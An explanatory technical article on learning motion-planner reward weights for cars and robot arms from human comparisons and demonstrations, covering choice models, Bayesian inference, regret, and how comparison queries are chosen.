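# Learning reward weights from human preferences for driving and robot-arm planners, and how well they transfer

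## What reward weights do in a motion planner

A motion planner is the program in an automated vehicle or robot that works out how the machine should move over the next few seconds. Many planners score possible movements and pick the one with the best score. The score depends on reward weights, which are numbers that set how much speed counts against other goals, such as comfort or distance from other cars. Engineers usually choose these weights by hand. Researchers have also learned them from people, either by recording how they drive or by showing them two movements and asking which they prefer. The practical question is whether weights learned in a few scenes produce movements people like in other scenes.

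A car comes up behind a tractor on a two-lane country road while another car approaches in the opposite lane. The first car can stay behind the tractor, overtake at once, or wait for the oncoming car to pass and then overtake. Each option is a trajectory, which is the vehicle's path over time, including its speed. Two trajectories can follow the same line on the road but differ in speed, for example if the car brakes in only one of them.

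The planner reduces each trajectory to a few numbers, its features, such as average speed or the closest distance to another car. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, allows a feature to be any function of the whole trajectory. That matters for closest distance, which is a minimum over the drive and not a sum of small amounts collected moment by moment. The usual score is then linear:

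R(trajectory) = w · φ(trajectory) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

Here φ is the list of features and w the list of weights. The planner's choice is the trajectory with the highest R among the feasible ones, meaning those that the vehicle can physically drive and that break no hard rule. With invented numbers, and each feature on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is best, the scene behind the tractor might look like this:

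| Trajectory | Progress | Clearance | Smoothness | Score with weights (5, 3, 2) | Score with weights (3, 4, 3) | Score with weights (7, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 6.7 | **7.8** | 5.6 |
| Overtake now | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 6.9 | 5.7 | **8.1** |
| Wait, then overtake | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | **7.3** | 7.4 | 7.2 |

The road and the options are the same in every column, so the manoeuvre changes only because the weights do. Doubling all the weights would not change the manoeuvre, since the choice depends only on their ratios.

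Much of the engineering literature writes the reward with its sign flipped, as a cost that the planner minimises. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) treats cost as reward times minus one. For example, the busiest simulated scenes in *QuickLAP* (2025) have target weights of 5 for speed, 2.5 for the lane, 20 for leaving the road, 40 for traffic cones, 50 for other cars and 3 for puddles. Roughly speaking, a car with these weights will drive through a puddle to avoid hitting a cone.

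A reward weight is hard to interpret without the units of its feature. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026) used hand-tuned starting weights that run from 0.1 on steering rate to 300 on sideways distance from the intended path, and most of that gap probably reflects units rather than importance. A linear score can also favour a specific value over anything higher or lower, if the feature measures deviation from that value. Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, define most features this way because the people they recorded liked to ride about 1.4 metres apart.

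### How planners use the weights

The direct way is to generate many trajectories and score them all. *Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019) describes such a planner on a Volkswagen prototype. In every planning cycle, the planner combines feasible accelerations and wheel angles, drops the less promising branches, and ends with about 4,000 candidates on average. Along the way it computes 12 features, including the gap between actual and target speed, the jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), and the closeness to the lane centre and the kerb. It then drives the candidate with the best weighted total among those that satisfy a set of fixed constraints.

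Model predictive control (MPC) treats planning as an optimisation problem over a short stretch of future motion. *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that looks for the lowest-cost sequence of states x and actions u. The sequence must start from the system's current state, follow the system's dynamics, x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), and keep all states and actions within set limits. The controller applies only the first action, then solves the whole problem again from the system's new state. If the car behind the tractor decides to pull out but the oncoming car turns out to be faster than predicted, the next round of planning can therefore favour staying behind, with the same weights.

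The two approaches overlap. Rosbach and colleagues run their sampling planner inside an MPC loop. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues' controller draws random variations on its current plan, averages them, giving low-cost variations far more influence, and executes only the first action of the result.

Reward weights usually do not fully determine what a planner does. Morales and Ferreri work with small one-person electric vehicles that travel side by side so that the passengers can talk. Their planner executes a candidate only if the vehicle's body stays clear of walls and objects for the first half second and the vehicle could still brake to a stop without contact. If no candidate passes, the vehicle stops, and no weight can override this. Such limits make learning weights from ordinary people less worrying, provided the limits themselves are right.

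### Where the weights come from

Engineers usually pick the weights. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues describe the normal practice as tuning them offline and leaving them fixed once the vehicle is in use. Tuning takes expertise and time, and it is hard to know when it is finished. According to Knox and colleagues, a full score for driving would have to cover progress, travel time, collisions, compliance with the law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience, and effects on everybody outside the car. They found no established method for deciding whether one such score is better than another. Designers mostly watch the resulting behaviour and adjust the score.

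Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on driving with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. They judged that the rewards in 13 of them included hints about how to drive as well as measures of what driving should achieve. One of these rewards penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from overtaking or from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

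A newer variant uses a language model to tune the weights. In Martinez-Baselga and colleagues' system, a passenger says something like "I'm feeling dizzy", GPT-4o-mini (a small model from 2024) proposes new weights, and the passenger approves a plain-language description of the change before it takes effect. In a simulated merge, the car averaged 3.33 metres per second for the dizzy passenger and 3.53 for one who was running very late. The difference is in the intended direction but small, partly because the surrounding traffic left little room to go faster.

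The second route is inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which starts from recorded behaviour and looks for the reward that best explains it. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car merging onto a congested freeway, where recordings of earlier merges show how typical drivers trade safety against speed. In the tractor example, recordings of drivers who wait and then overtake would fit the weights (5, 3, 2) and count against the other two columns of the table. They would also fit many other weights, and even a reward of zero for everything, since every trajectory then ties for best. Arora and Doshi treat this ambiguity as a central difficulty of IRL.

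IRL can still beat hand tuning. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far the planner's choice was from a human's drive. Starting from random weights, learning cut the average distance by 73% on a straight test segment and 43% on a curvy one. Starting from an expert's weights, it cut the distance by 22% and 4%, so on the curvy segment the expert's weights were already nearly as good as the learned ones. They recorded these drives in static surroundings with object recognition switched off, so the results don't cover overtaking.

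Morales and Ferreri fitted weights to 409 minutes of driving by ten pairs of people. At each sampled instant, the planner generated its candidates, and the one closest to what the driver did over the next three seconds counted as the driver's choice. They then refitted the weights ten times, leaving out one pair each time. The left-out pairs' choices scored 0.898 on average, where 1 means the driver's choice ranked first and 0.5 is chance. This is a good result for transferring preferences between people. Several weights in the final planner still differ from the fitted ones, because a fit to single instants misses problems that build up over a run, such as two vehicles swapping sides or one spinning in place.

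IRL also needs people who can demonstrate what they want. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues point out in *Active preference-based learning of reward functions* that this is hard for an aggressive driving manoeuvre or a robot arm with many joints, and that people also struggle to put a number on how good a movement is. Someone steering an arm by remote control has to coordinate all its joints at once, so the recording will include their mistakes as well as the movement they wanted. Bıyık adds that habits and biases can make demonstrations differ from what people would choose, and that some people may want a car to drive more timidly than they do.

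People can compare trajectories without demonstrating the task themselves. The system shows a person two trajectories and asks which they prefer, so even a passenger who has never held a licence can say whether they would rather wait behind a tractor. A choice model, which gives the probability of each answer under given weights, is then used to estimate the weights from the answers. A comparison provides less information than a demonstration, because a demonstration contains an action for every moment of the drive, while a comparison shows only which whole trajectory the person preferred. Bıyık regards this as the main limitation of the approach.

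### Why weights might carry over to new scenes

In principle, reward weights still apply when the situation changes, because they describe what the person wants from a drive and the planner can use them to compute a new motion. Suppose a system instead copied a good overtake of a tractor: pull out after two seconds, move one lane to the left, return after seven. Behind a long lorry, the same motion would bring the car back into its lane too early.

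Arora and Doshi, crediting the computer scientist Stuart Russell, argue that even a slight change in the environment can make a policy (a rule that says which action to take in each state) unusable, while a reward function often still works and at most needs to be extended to cover new states. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, give the example of a robot that carries dishes around a kitchen, with path length and collision risk as its features. If the robot had the user's exact weights, it could compute the user's preferred trajectory in any other kitchen where the same features apply.

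There is some practical evidence for this, though it is hard to interpret. Morales and Ferreri tested their planner in simulation on four cone layouts that no person had driven. In 24 runs neither vehicle touched a wall or a cone, although two runs ended with one vehicle halted while it waited for its partner to reverse out of a corner. The braking rules and the later changes to the weights also contributed to this result, so it does not show the effect of the learned weights alone. There was also no human driving on these layouts to compare with.

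Planners that score trajectories do not always outperform those that produce them directly. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) notes that driving planners that learn a cost for every patch of the map have often planned worse than networks that output a path directly. It attributes this to much of the learning going into places the car could never reach. That criticism applies more to learned cost maps than to a dozen weighted features, but the argument for transfer still assumes that everything else works.

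Learned weights transfer to a new scene only if the features that mattered where people gave their answers are also the ones that matter there. If no feature measures grip, a planner will overtake on ice as it would on a dry road, whatever the weights. A feature can also have the wrong form. The drivers whom Morales and Ferreri recorded kept switching between a close diagonal formation and a wider side-by-side one. The score allowed only one preferred distance, so the planner settled between the two, at about 1.16 metres, and no choice of weights could have reproduced the switching.

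People must also weigh the features the same way in both places. In a test by Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, a language model set weights for a car that had already merged safely and had a clear road ahead. When the simulated car used those weights from the start of the merge, it crashed.

The argument also assumes that the planner finds the best trajectory, or one close to it. Even 4,000 candidates may leave out the one a person would like most. The candidates of Morales and Ferreri are simple arcs, which cannot express "slow down, then move behind the partner", so the planner could not choose that manoeuvre however highly it would have scored. To an observer, this failure looks like bad weights. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that the common practice of judging a reward by the behaviour it produces does not separate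 faults in the reward from faults in the search.

### Regret and relative reward

The remaining assumption is that the weights are accurate enough, and that calls for a measure of how much an error costs. Regret is the reward a person loses, by their own weights, because the planner used other weights. Relative reward is what they get as a share of the best they could have had. With w for the person's true weights and w′ for the learned ones:

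regret = R(best trajectory under w, scored with w) − R(best trajectory under w′, scored with w)

relative reward = R(best trajectory under w′, scored with w) ÷ R(best trajectory under w, scored with w)

Suppose the passenger behind the tractor has true weights (5, 3, 2). Their best trajectory is to wait and then overtake, which has a reward of 7.3. If the system has learned (3, 4, 3), the car stays behind the tractor, which has a reward of 6.7 under the passenger's true weights. The regret is 0.6 and the relative reward is about 92%. If the system had learned (4.5, 3.5, 2), the weights would still be wrong, but the car would wait and then overtake, so the regret would be zero.

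Doubling the passenger's weights doubles the regret but doesn't change the relative reward. Subtracting 5 points from every score leaves the regret at 0.6 but lowers the relative reward to 74%. Relative rewards from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies set the zero point of their scores in the same way. When all rewards are negative, Wilde and Alonso-Mora invert the ratio. If rewards can be positive or negative, the scores need rescaling before the ratio is calculated.

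Both measures also require the true weights, which nobody knows for a real person, so researchers mostly compute the measures with simulated users. These are programs with known weights that answer comparisons in place of people.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora use a small example to show why regret must be measured for a particular scene. A robot moves at constant speed along curved paths, and the score weighs path length against jerk. The simulated user gives both a weight of 0.5. One estimate puts them at 0.4 and 0.6, the other at 0.6 and 0.4, so the two are equally far from the true weights. For one goal, the first estimate has a regret of 0.08 and the second 0.52. For another goal, the first has a regret of 0.17 and the second has none.

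## How comparisons between trajectories become weights

The choice model, which links a person's weights to their answers, is usually logistic:

P(person picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [R(A) − R(B)]))

R is the weighted score w · φ. If A and B score equally, the probability that the person picks A is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows. The rationality parameter β sets how fast the probability rises with that lead. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and at a very high β they almost always pick the trajectory with the higher score. Economists and psychologists know this choice model as the Luce–Shepard rule, and machine-learning papers often call it the Bradley–Terry model.

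The model assumes, plausibly, that people are most likely to make mistakes when the options are close. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of asking someone whether they would rather have their car merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour. Most people can't tell the difference, so their answer provides little information about their weights.

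### From an answer to a posterior

The system starts with a prior, which gives each possible set of weights a probability before anyone has answered. Bayes' rule then multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood, meaning the probability that a person with those weights would have given the answer the system received:

posterior(w) ∝ P(answer | w) · prior(w)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The system divides the products by their sum so that they add up to 1, and it multiplies again after each new answer. This assumes that each answer depends only on its question and the person's weights.

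Suppose there are two features, progress and comfort, and three equally likely sets of weights. Trajectory A has feature values (1.0, 0.2) and B has (0.4, 0.9). The person picks B, and β is 5.

| Weights (progress, comfort) | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of picking B | Posterior after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
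| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

Averaging the three sets of weights by their posterior probabilities gives about (0.36, 0.64). In a new scene, the planner must choose between trajectory C, with features (0.9, 0.3), and trajectory D, with features (0.5, 0.6). Under the average weights, C scores 0.52 and D scores 0.56, so the planner picks D. A person whose true weights are (0.5, 0.5) would prefer C, by 0.60 to 0.55. For them, choosing D gives a regret of 0.05 and a relative reward of about 92%.

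The error arises because the choices in the two scenes depend on different trade-offs between progress and comfort. Leaving noise aside, picking B over A shows that the person's weight on progress is at most 1.17 times their weight on comfort. C beats D whenever that ratio is above 0.75, so the first answer doesn't determine which of the two the person prefers, and the planner may choose the wrong one. If the person now compares C with D and picks C, the posterior probabilities become 0.17, 0.44 and 0.39, the average weights move to about (0.43, 0.57), and the planner switches to C, which scores only very slightly higher than D.

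The planner's choice also depends on the assumed β. With β = 1, the original answer would count as weaker evidence, the average weights would be about (0.46, 0.54), and the planner would have picked C from the start. That result is luck and doesn't justify a low β, but it shows that after only a few answers, the assumed noise level can determine which manoeuvre the planner picks.

Real weights vary continuously, and a planner may have a dozen of them, so no table can list every possibility. Bıyık and colleagues draw samples from the posterior with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The algorithm starts from some set of weights and proposes a small random change. If the new weights have a higher product of prior and likelihood, it moves there. If the product is lower, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old one, and otherwise stays put. After many steps,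 it has spent time at each set of weights in proportion to the posterior. Because it uses only ratios, it never computes the sum over all possible weights. Sadigh and colleagues, who applied the approach to driving in 2017, used a log-concave distribution over the weights. Such a distribution has a single peak, so the sampler can't get stuck on a lower one.

The planner still needs one set of weights. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) uses the posterior mean. This is well justified for a linear score, because a trajectory's score under the average weights equals its average score over the posterior, so the planner picks the trajectory with the highest expected reward. The common alternative is to find the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. That is simpler with large models, but it discards information about how uncertain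 the weights are.

### Why the scale is arbitrary and an answer is worth at most one bit

β and the weights enter the choice model only as a product. If all the weights double and β halves, every answer keeps the same probability, so comparisons alone can't determine both β and the scale of the weights, and the system has to fix one of them. In the example, the weights add up to 1. Bıyık and colleagues instead set β to 1 for comparisons and limit the length of the weight vector to at most 1, so that a short vector describes a person who answers noisily.

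Comparisons also can't determine the zero point of the reward, because adding 5 to every trajectory's reward leaves the differences between trajectories, and therefore people's answers, unchanged.

A choice between two options can convey at most one bit, the information in a fair coin toss. It reaches that limit only if both answers are equally likely beforehand and the person's weights fully determine the answer. In the example, the system gave B a probability of 0.54, close to even, but because of the noise the expected information about the weights was only about 0.3 bits. Identifying one of three equally likely sets of weights takes almost 1.6 bits, so one answer could not have been enough. Query rules, which choose the next comparison, are meant to get more information from each answer.

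### Richer answers and more flexible rewards

One way to get more information is to offer more answers. Bıyık and colleagues add an "About Equal" button and a parameter δ for the smallest difference a person can perceive. With β = 1, the probabilities become:

P(picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P("About Equal") = (exp(2δ) − 1) · P(picks A) · P(picks B)

At δ = 1, the value used in the experiments, the model gives a 46% probability that a person comparing two equally good trajectories presses the button. At δ = 0, that probability is zero and the model reduces to the ordinary choice model. In the 2020 simulations, the button reduced wrong answers because simulated users no longer had to guess between near-identical trajectories.

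Wilde and colleagues replace the buttons with a slider that runs from strongly preferring one trajectory to strongly preferring the other. Without noise, simply choosing a trajectory only rules out the weights on one side of a boundary, while a slider position short of either end gives an equation for the weights. Suppose the slider reaches its end at a reward difference of 0.5, and the person moves it a tenth of the way from the middle towards B. Then B's reward is 0.05 higher than A's, and among weights that add up to 1, only (0.5, 0.5) fits. This slider answer would have corrected the mistake that the planner made in the scene with C and D after learning from a simple choice.

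People use sliders differently, so the reward difference that "all the way" represents has to be learned for each person. Wilde and colleagues estimate it along with the weights, and model the slider position as having random error. They prove that without noise, the worst-case error from slider answers is never larger than from plain choices on the same questions. The slider also did better in their driving simulation and two user studies.

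Demonstrations can supply the prior. Bıyık and colleagues assume that people are more likely to demonstrate trajectories with a high reward, which gives:

prior(w | demonstrations) ∝ exp(β_D · w · [sum of the demonstrations' features]) · prior(w)

β_D is 0.02, versus 1 for comparisons, so the system treats demonstrations as much noisier evidence. The formula is an approximation that ignores which other trajectories were available, so a fast demonstration raises the weight on speed even if every possible trajectory was fast.

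With simulated users, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons gave as high a weight similarity as 30 comparisons alone in a driving simulator, 35 in a lunar-landing game and 20 with a simulated robot arm. For the arm, three demonstrations were worse than one. Bıyık and colleagues' explanation is that good demonstrations are hard to give with an arm, which made the system confident in the wrong weights.

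*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the linear score used by all these methods with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, here over possible ways of turning features into a reward. The only assumption is that trajectories with similar features have similar rewards. In the paper's example, a robot arm plays mini-golf with eight targets of different value. A linear score would need something like a separate distance feature for every target, while the Gaussian process needs only the speed and angle of the shot. A Gaussian process could also represent the two preferred riding distances that Morales and Ferreri recorded, which their linear score had to average.

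The inference follows the same steps, with some changes. The choice model replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve, which has almost the same shape. The system sets the reward at one reference point to zero because comparisons don't determine the zero point. The exact posterior is no longer a Gaussian process, so the method approximates it with a Gaussian centered at its peak.

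The Gaussian process's flexibility is a disadvantage for transfer. A linear score extends to any feature value, though the result may be wrong. The Gaussian process learns little about trajectories unlike those the person compared, so its estimate for them drifts back towards the starting assumption. It also becomes computationally demanding with many features.

### Whether people judge summed reward or regret

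The methods above assume that people compare the rewards of the two trajectories. In research that uses short clips, this usually means the sum of the rewards collected during each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people judge something else. One of their examples compares two clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash turns away and only scrapes the wall. The first clip contains no penalty and the second a small one, so summed reward favours the first, although most people would presumably prefer the second.

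Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far a clip falls short of the best possible driving. They call this the clip's regret. It differs from the regret of a planner with wrong weights, because it uses the person's own weights throughout and measures the quality of the actions shown. If nothing in the scene is random:

clip regret = V(start) − [summed reward in the clip + V(end)]

V is the highest total reward still obtainable from a given situation. The clip that ends in front of the wall has a very low V(end) and therefore a high regret. As before, the probability of picking a clip follows the logistic curve, with the difference in regret replacing the difference in summed reward.

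The two models agree if both clips start in the same situation, involve no chance, and run until the task is over. Two clips that each show a car getting all the way past a tractor nearly meet these conditions. But if one clip ends with the car still in the oncoming lane, the viewer has to imagine the rest. Showing the whole manoeuvre avoids much of this problem.

To test the models, Knox and colleagues taught people a game in which a delivery van moves across a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost a small amount, so the researchers knew the true reward. They collected 1,812 answers from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the regret model gave the actual answers a typical probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for the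 summed-reward model, so it was better but still a weak predictor of single answers.

The difference mattered most when there were few answers. With about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model produced a reward that led to near-optimal play more often than the summed-reward model did. With about 180 or more, both models always did. The summed-reward model did this well partly because the researchers had added extra questions to help it. Without them, it had done worse than random play.

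Knox and colleagues also prove that unlimited answers based on regret are enough to recover a reward with the same optimal behaviour as the true one. Answers based on summed reward are not always enough, because adding a constant to the reward for every step changes no comparison between clips of equal length but can make a van that would hurry to its destination avoid arriving. A planner that always looks the same number of seconds ahead doesn't have this problem, because the constant adds the same amount to every candidate trajectory.

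### What a wrong choice model does to the learned reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people choose between trajectories by regret but the system assumes they choose by summed reward, the system learns an approximation of the optimal advantage instead of the reward. An action's optimal advantage measures how far it falls short of the best action in the same situation. It is zero for the best action and negative for every worse one.

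In the original environment, a planner given the exact advantage as its reward behaves just as it would with the true reward, and planning is easier because the immediate reward already identifies the best action. But estimation errors can push the best action's advantage away from zero. If a loop of actions then has a positive total reward, the planner can gain by repeating it forever.

Learned advantages can transfer poorly because an advantage depends on the place as well as on the person's goals. Suppose that turning left at a farm is the quickest way into town. A system that learns advantages will learn that left turns at the farm are good. If the road into town moves, the system will keep sending the car left, whereas a true reward for arriving quickly would still work. A linear score with a few features usually can't store something so specific. It would probably assign the viewer's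 expectations to whichever feature correlates with them. For example, it might put a large penalty on time in the oncoming lane when the person only feared a collision.

The regret model has its own weakness, since it assumes that people know which actions are best. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, replace V(end) with the person's own estimate of the reward still to come, right or wrong, and call the total the bootstrapped return:

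score of a clip = summed reward in the clip + person's estimate of future reward

A passenger who wrongly believes that an automated car brakes as slowly as a tired human will reject clips in which it follows another car closely. A system that uses the regret model and has accurate information about the brakes may infer that the passenger dislikes short gaps for their own sake. The bootstrapped model can instead attribute the dislike to an expected crash, and the planner can then discard that expectation and keep the learned reward.

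Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works if the person's choices between clips are consistent with their preferences over complete futures. The method also recovers a suitable reward from people who judge by summed reward, whereas the summed-reward model generally fails on people who look ahead. However, the system has to learn the person's expectations as well as their reward, which is hard to do from a few dozen one-bit answers. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses the same choice model. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a compromise in which people only need to understand what follows from the behaviour they are watching, not what the best behaviour would be.

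### Tests with people since 2025

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether researchers can change how people answer. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, often uses such comparisons.) They used the delivery game again and randomly assigned people to different instructions.

Showing people each clip's summed reward or its regret moved their answers towards the quantity shown, in groups of 39 to 43. This is impractical because it requires the true reward. Training people to calculate one of the two quantities also worked, with 10 people per group. However, answers from people trained on summed reward produced a worse reward function than untrained people's answers, despite fitting the assumed model better. The researchers attribute the worse reward function to limits on what can be learned from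 summed-reward answers.

In a follow-up, people trained on the van game and then judged clips from a new game with a spaceship. Training on summed reward still affected their judgments, while training on regret did not, probably because the calculation tired people out. Yet untrained people followed the regret model more closely than trained people followed the summed-reward model. This supports the 2022 finding, though the follow-up had only 10 people per group and used another grid game.

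Wording had smaller effects. Compared with the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", asking which path had better immediate outcomes shifted answers slightly towards summed reward. Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not significantly shift answers towards regret, perhaps because they already fit the regret model closely. Both reworded questions produced near-optimal rewards more often than the neutral one. In a version of the game with random teleporting, neither of two reworded questions significantly moved answers towards its intended model. A study of driving preferences should report its exact question, since "which ride would you rather have?" and "which car drove better?" may lead to different weights.

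In a robotics study, *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's summed reward on the screen to help when they were unsure. In one kind of comparison, most still preferred the clip with the lower sum because the other movement looked clumsy or indirect. Five people are too few to settle the dispute, and clumsiness might be a feature that the reward left out. But the disagreement is notable because the display should have pushed them towards the higher sum.

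People may also give rare disasters more weight than their probability justifies. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) study robots that move among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. They compare the usual assumption, that people weigh outcomes by their probabilities, with cumulative prospect theory, which gives extra weight to losses and unlikely events. When simulated users followed prospect theory, a system that assumed the theory learned rewards with much lower regret than one that made the usual assumption. These early experiments measure how much regret increases when a system ignores such attitudes to risk, but not how common the attitudes are among real pedestrians or passengers.

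## How the system chooses which comparison to ask for

Few people will compare hundreds of pairs of trajectories, so the system has to choose informative ones. A random pair often provides little information, because the answer is predictable or the two trajectories are too similar to tell apart. A query rule scores each possible pair using the current posterior. The system asks about the pair with the highest score, updates the posterior with the answer, and scores the pairs again.

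This procedure is greedy, meaning it looks for the best next question without considering later ones. Finding the best sequence of questions is NP-hard, so no known method does it in reasonable time when there are many possible questions.

### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues chose questions for a driving simulation by volume removal. In each Bayesian update, the probabilities add up to less than 1 until the system rescales them, and the missing part is the volume removed. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, score a question by whichever answer would remove less:

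score(A, B) = min{ E[1 − P(A | w)], E[1 − P(B | w)] }

P(A | w) is the probability that a person with weights w picks A, and E is the average over the current posterior.

Volume removal makes most sense when the person answering never makes mistakes. Each answer then rules out some weights completely, and the volume removed is the share of the posterior those weights held. The best question splits the posterior in half, so ten such questions would leave about a thousandth of it. In the simulation, volume removal approached the true weights faster than methods that either didn't choose their questions or didn't construct new trajectories for them.

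The greedy rule also has a theoretical guarantee. If an ideal strategy that can plan ahead and adapt to every answer removes a certain volume with N questions, the greedy rule removes at least a fraction 1 − ε of that volume with N · ln(1/ε) questions. Reaching 95% of the ideal volume therefore takes at most about three times as many questions. As Bıyık and Sadigh restate it, the guarantee assumes that the logistic choice model is exactly right, that sampling weights and trajectories introduces no error, and that the optimiser always finds the question with the highest score. It covers only the volume removed, so it doesn't limit the error in the weights or the planner's regret.

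### Why identical trajectories get the top score

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a serious flaw in volume removal. Suppose the system shows the same trajectory twice. Under the logistic model, a person picks each copy with probability one half, whatever their weights. The answer therefore halves the probability of every set of weights, which counts as a removed volume of 0.50, the highest possible score. Rescaling then doubles all the probabilities, leaving the posterior unchanged.

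The earlier example, with three equally likely sets of weights and β = 5, gives these scores before the person has answered anything:

| Question | Volume removed, worse answer | Volume removed, average | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same trajectory twice | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |
| A or B | 0.46 | 0.497 | 0.30 |
| C or D | 0.45 | 0.494 | 0.11 |

The second column of scores follows the 2019 paper, which averages over the two answers instead of taking the worse one. The gap is smaller there, but the order is the same, so volume removal would still choose the useless question. The paper's proof squares the probabilities before averaging them, while its working formula averages them before squaring. With the proof's order, the A–B question would score 0.31 and the identical pair would still score 0.50.

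Bıyık and colleagues conclude that volume removal works in practice because its optimiser usually fails to find the best-scoring question and returns a more useful one instead. The guarantee assumes that the optimiser succeeds, so this conclusion undermines it. A system that met all the guarantee's conditions could keep asking people to compare identical trajectories forever.

The flaw depends on the choice model. To speed up their sampling, Bıyık and Sadigh replaced the logistic curve with a simpler function:

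P(A | w) ≈ min(1, exp(β · [R(A) − R(B)]))

This isn't a true probability, since both answers get a value of 1 when the trajectories tie. But if volume removal also uses it to compute the scores, a question comparing identical trajectories scores 0 and the A–B question scores 0.27. An "About Equal" button also prevents questions with identical trajectories from scoring highest.

### Information gain

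Bıyık and colleagues' alternative is to choose the question whose answer should reduce the uncertainty about the weights the most. They measure uncertainty by entropy, H, which for a two-way choice is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The expected information gain is:

score(A, B) = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

The first term is the system's uncertainty about how the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the system knew the person's weights, which comes from the person's difficulty in choosing. For the A–B question, the first term is 0.996 bits and the second is 0.693, so the score is 0.30 bits. For identical trajectories, both terms are 1 bit, so the score is zero.

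Subtracting the second term makes the rule favour questions that people can answer. Suppose half of the plausible weights make a person almost certain to pick the first trajectory, and the other half make them almost certain to pick the second. The system can't predict the answer, but the person can choose easily, and their answer provides almost one bit of information. Volume removal gives this question a score of 0.50, the same as a pair that nobody can choose between.

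The two terms also determine what makes a good pair. *Improving through Interaction*, a 2026 paper on searching for behaviours that people like, shows that the first term is largest when both trajectories score equally under the current best estimate of the weights. The second term is largest when the trajectories' features are as far apart as possible. The A–B question nearly meets both conditions, because the average weights of (0.5, 0.5) give two very different trajectories scores of 0.60 and 0.65.

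Whether the questions are easy depends on the choice model. In the logistic model, a question is hard only if the two rewards are close, but a person may also struggle when six features change at once, even if one trajectory is much better for them. The model also treats every answer as a new random draw. After the person picks B over A in the example, asking the same question again would score 0.20 bits, and asking about C and D only 0.08. A person would probably repeat their first answer, so a practical system should exclude questions it has already asked.

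Information gain has the same form of guarantee as volume removal, with information in place of volume. The guarantee assumes a finite set of possible questions and no sampling error. The two scores take about the same amount of computation.

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on 100 simulated users in each of four tasks, including driving and a robot arm reaching around obstacles. In all four, information gain needed fewer questions to bring the learned weights close to the true ones. It also led users to choose the trajectory with the lower true reward less often. In driving, they made this mistake 3.5 times on average with information gain and 5.3 times with volume removal. For the arm, the averages were 3.5 and 5.1. When users could also answer "About Equal", the averages fell to 1.7 and 2.2 in driving, and to 1.6 and 2.1 for the arm.

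The difference was largest in the early questions, which matters if people only answer a few. However, information gain produced only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions, so much of its lead over volume removal on this measure came from volume removal choosing unusually hard pairs. The simulated users also followed the choice model that the system assumed.

### When to stop asking

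Each question costs the person some time and attention. Bıyık and colleagues subtract this cost from the information gain:

net value(question) = information gain − cost

The system stops asking questions when every available question has a negative net value. If the penalty for each question in the example is 0.2 bits, the A–B question is worth asking at the start and the C–D question is not.

To decide whether to keep asking questions, the system only has to look one question ahead, because information has diminishing returns. On average, a question provides no more information later than it would now. If the best question now has a net value of −0.05, asking ten more questions would have a net value of at most −0.5, so planning further ahead can't justify continuing. This proof assumes the system has found the best question. If its search misses a good one, it may stop too early.

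The cost can vary between questions. In the simulations, questions had a lower cost when the trajectories differed mainly in one feature, because such pairs were assumed to be easier to interpret. The researchers used 100 simulated users to set the general level of the cost so that questioning would end roughly when the weight similarity levelled off. With 100 new users, the rule ended questioning close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest.

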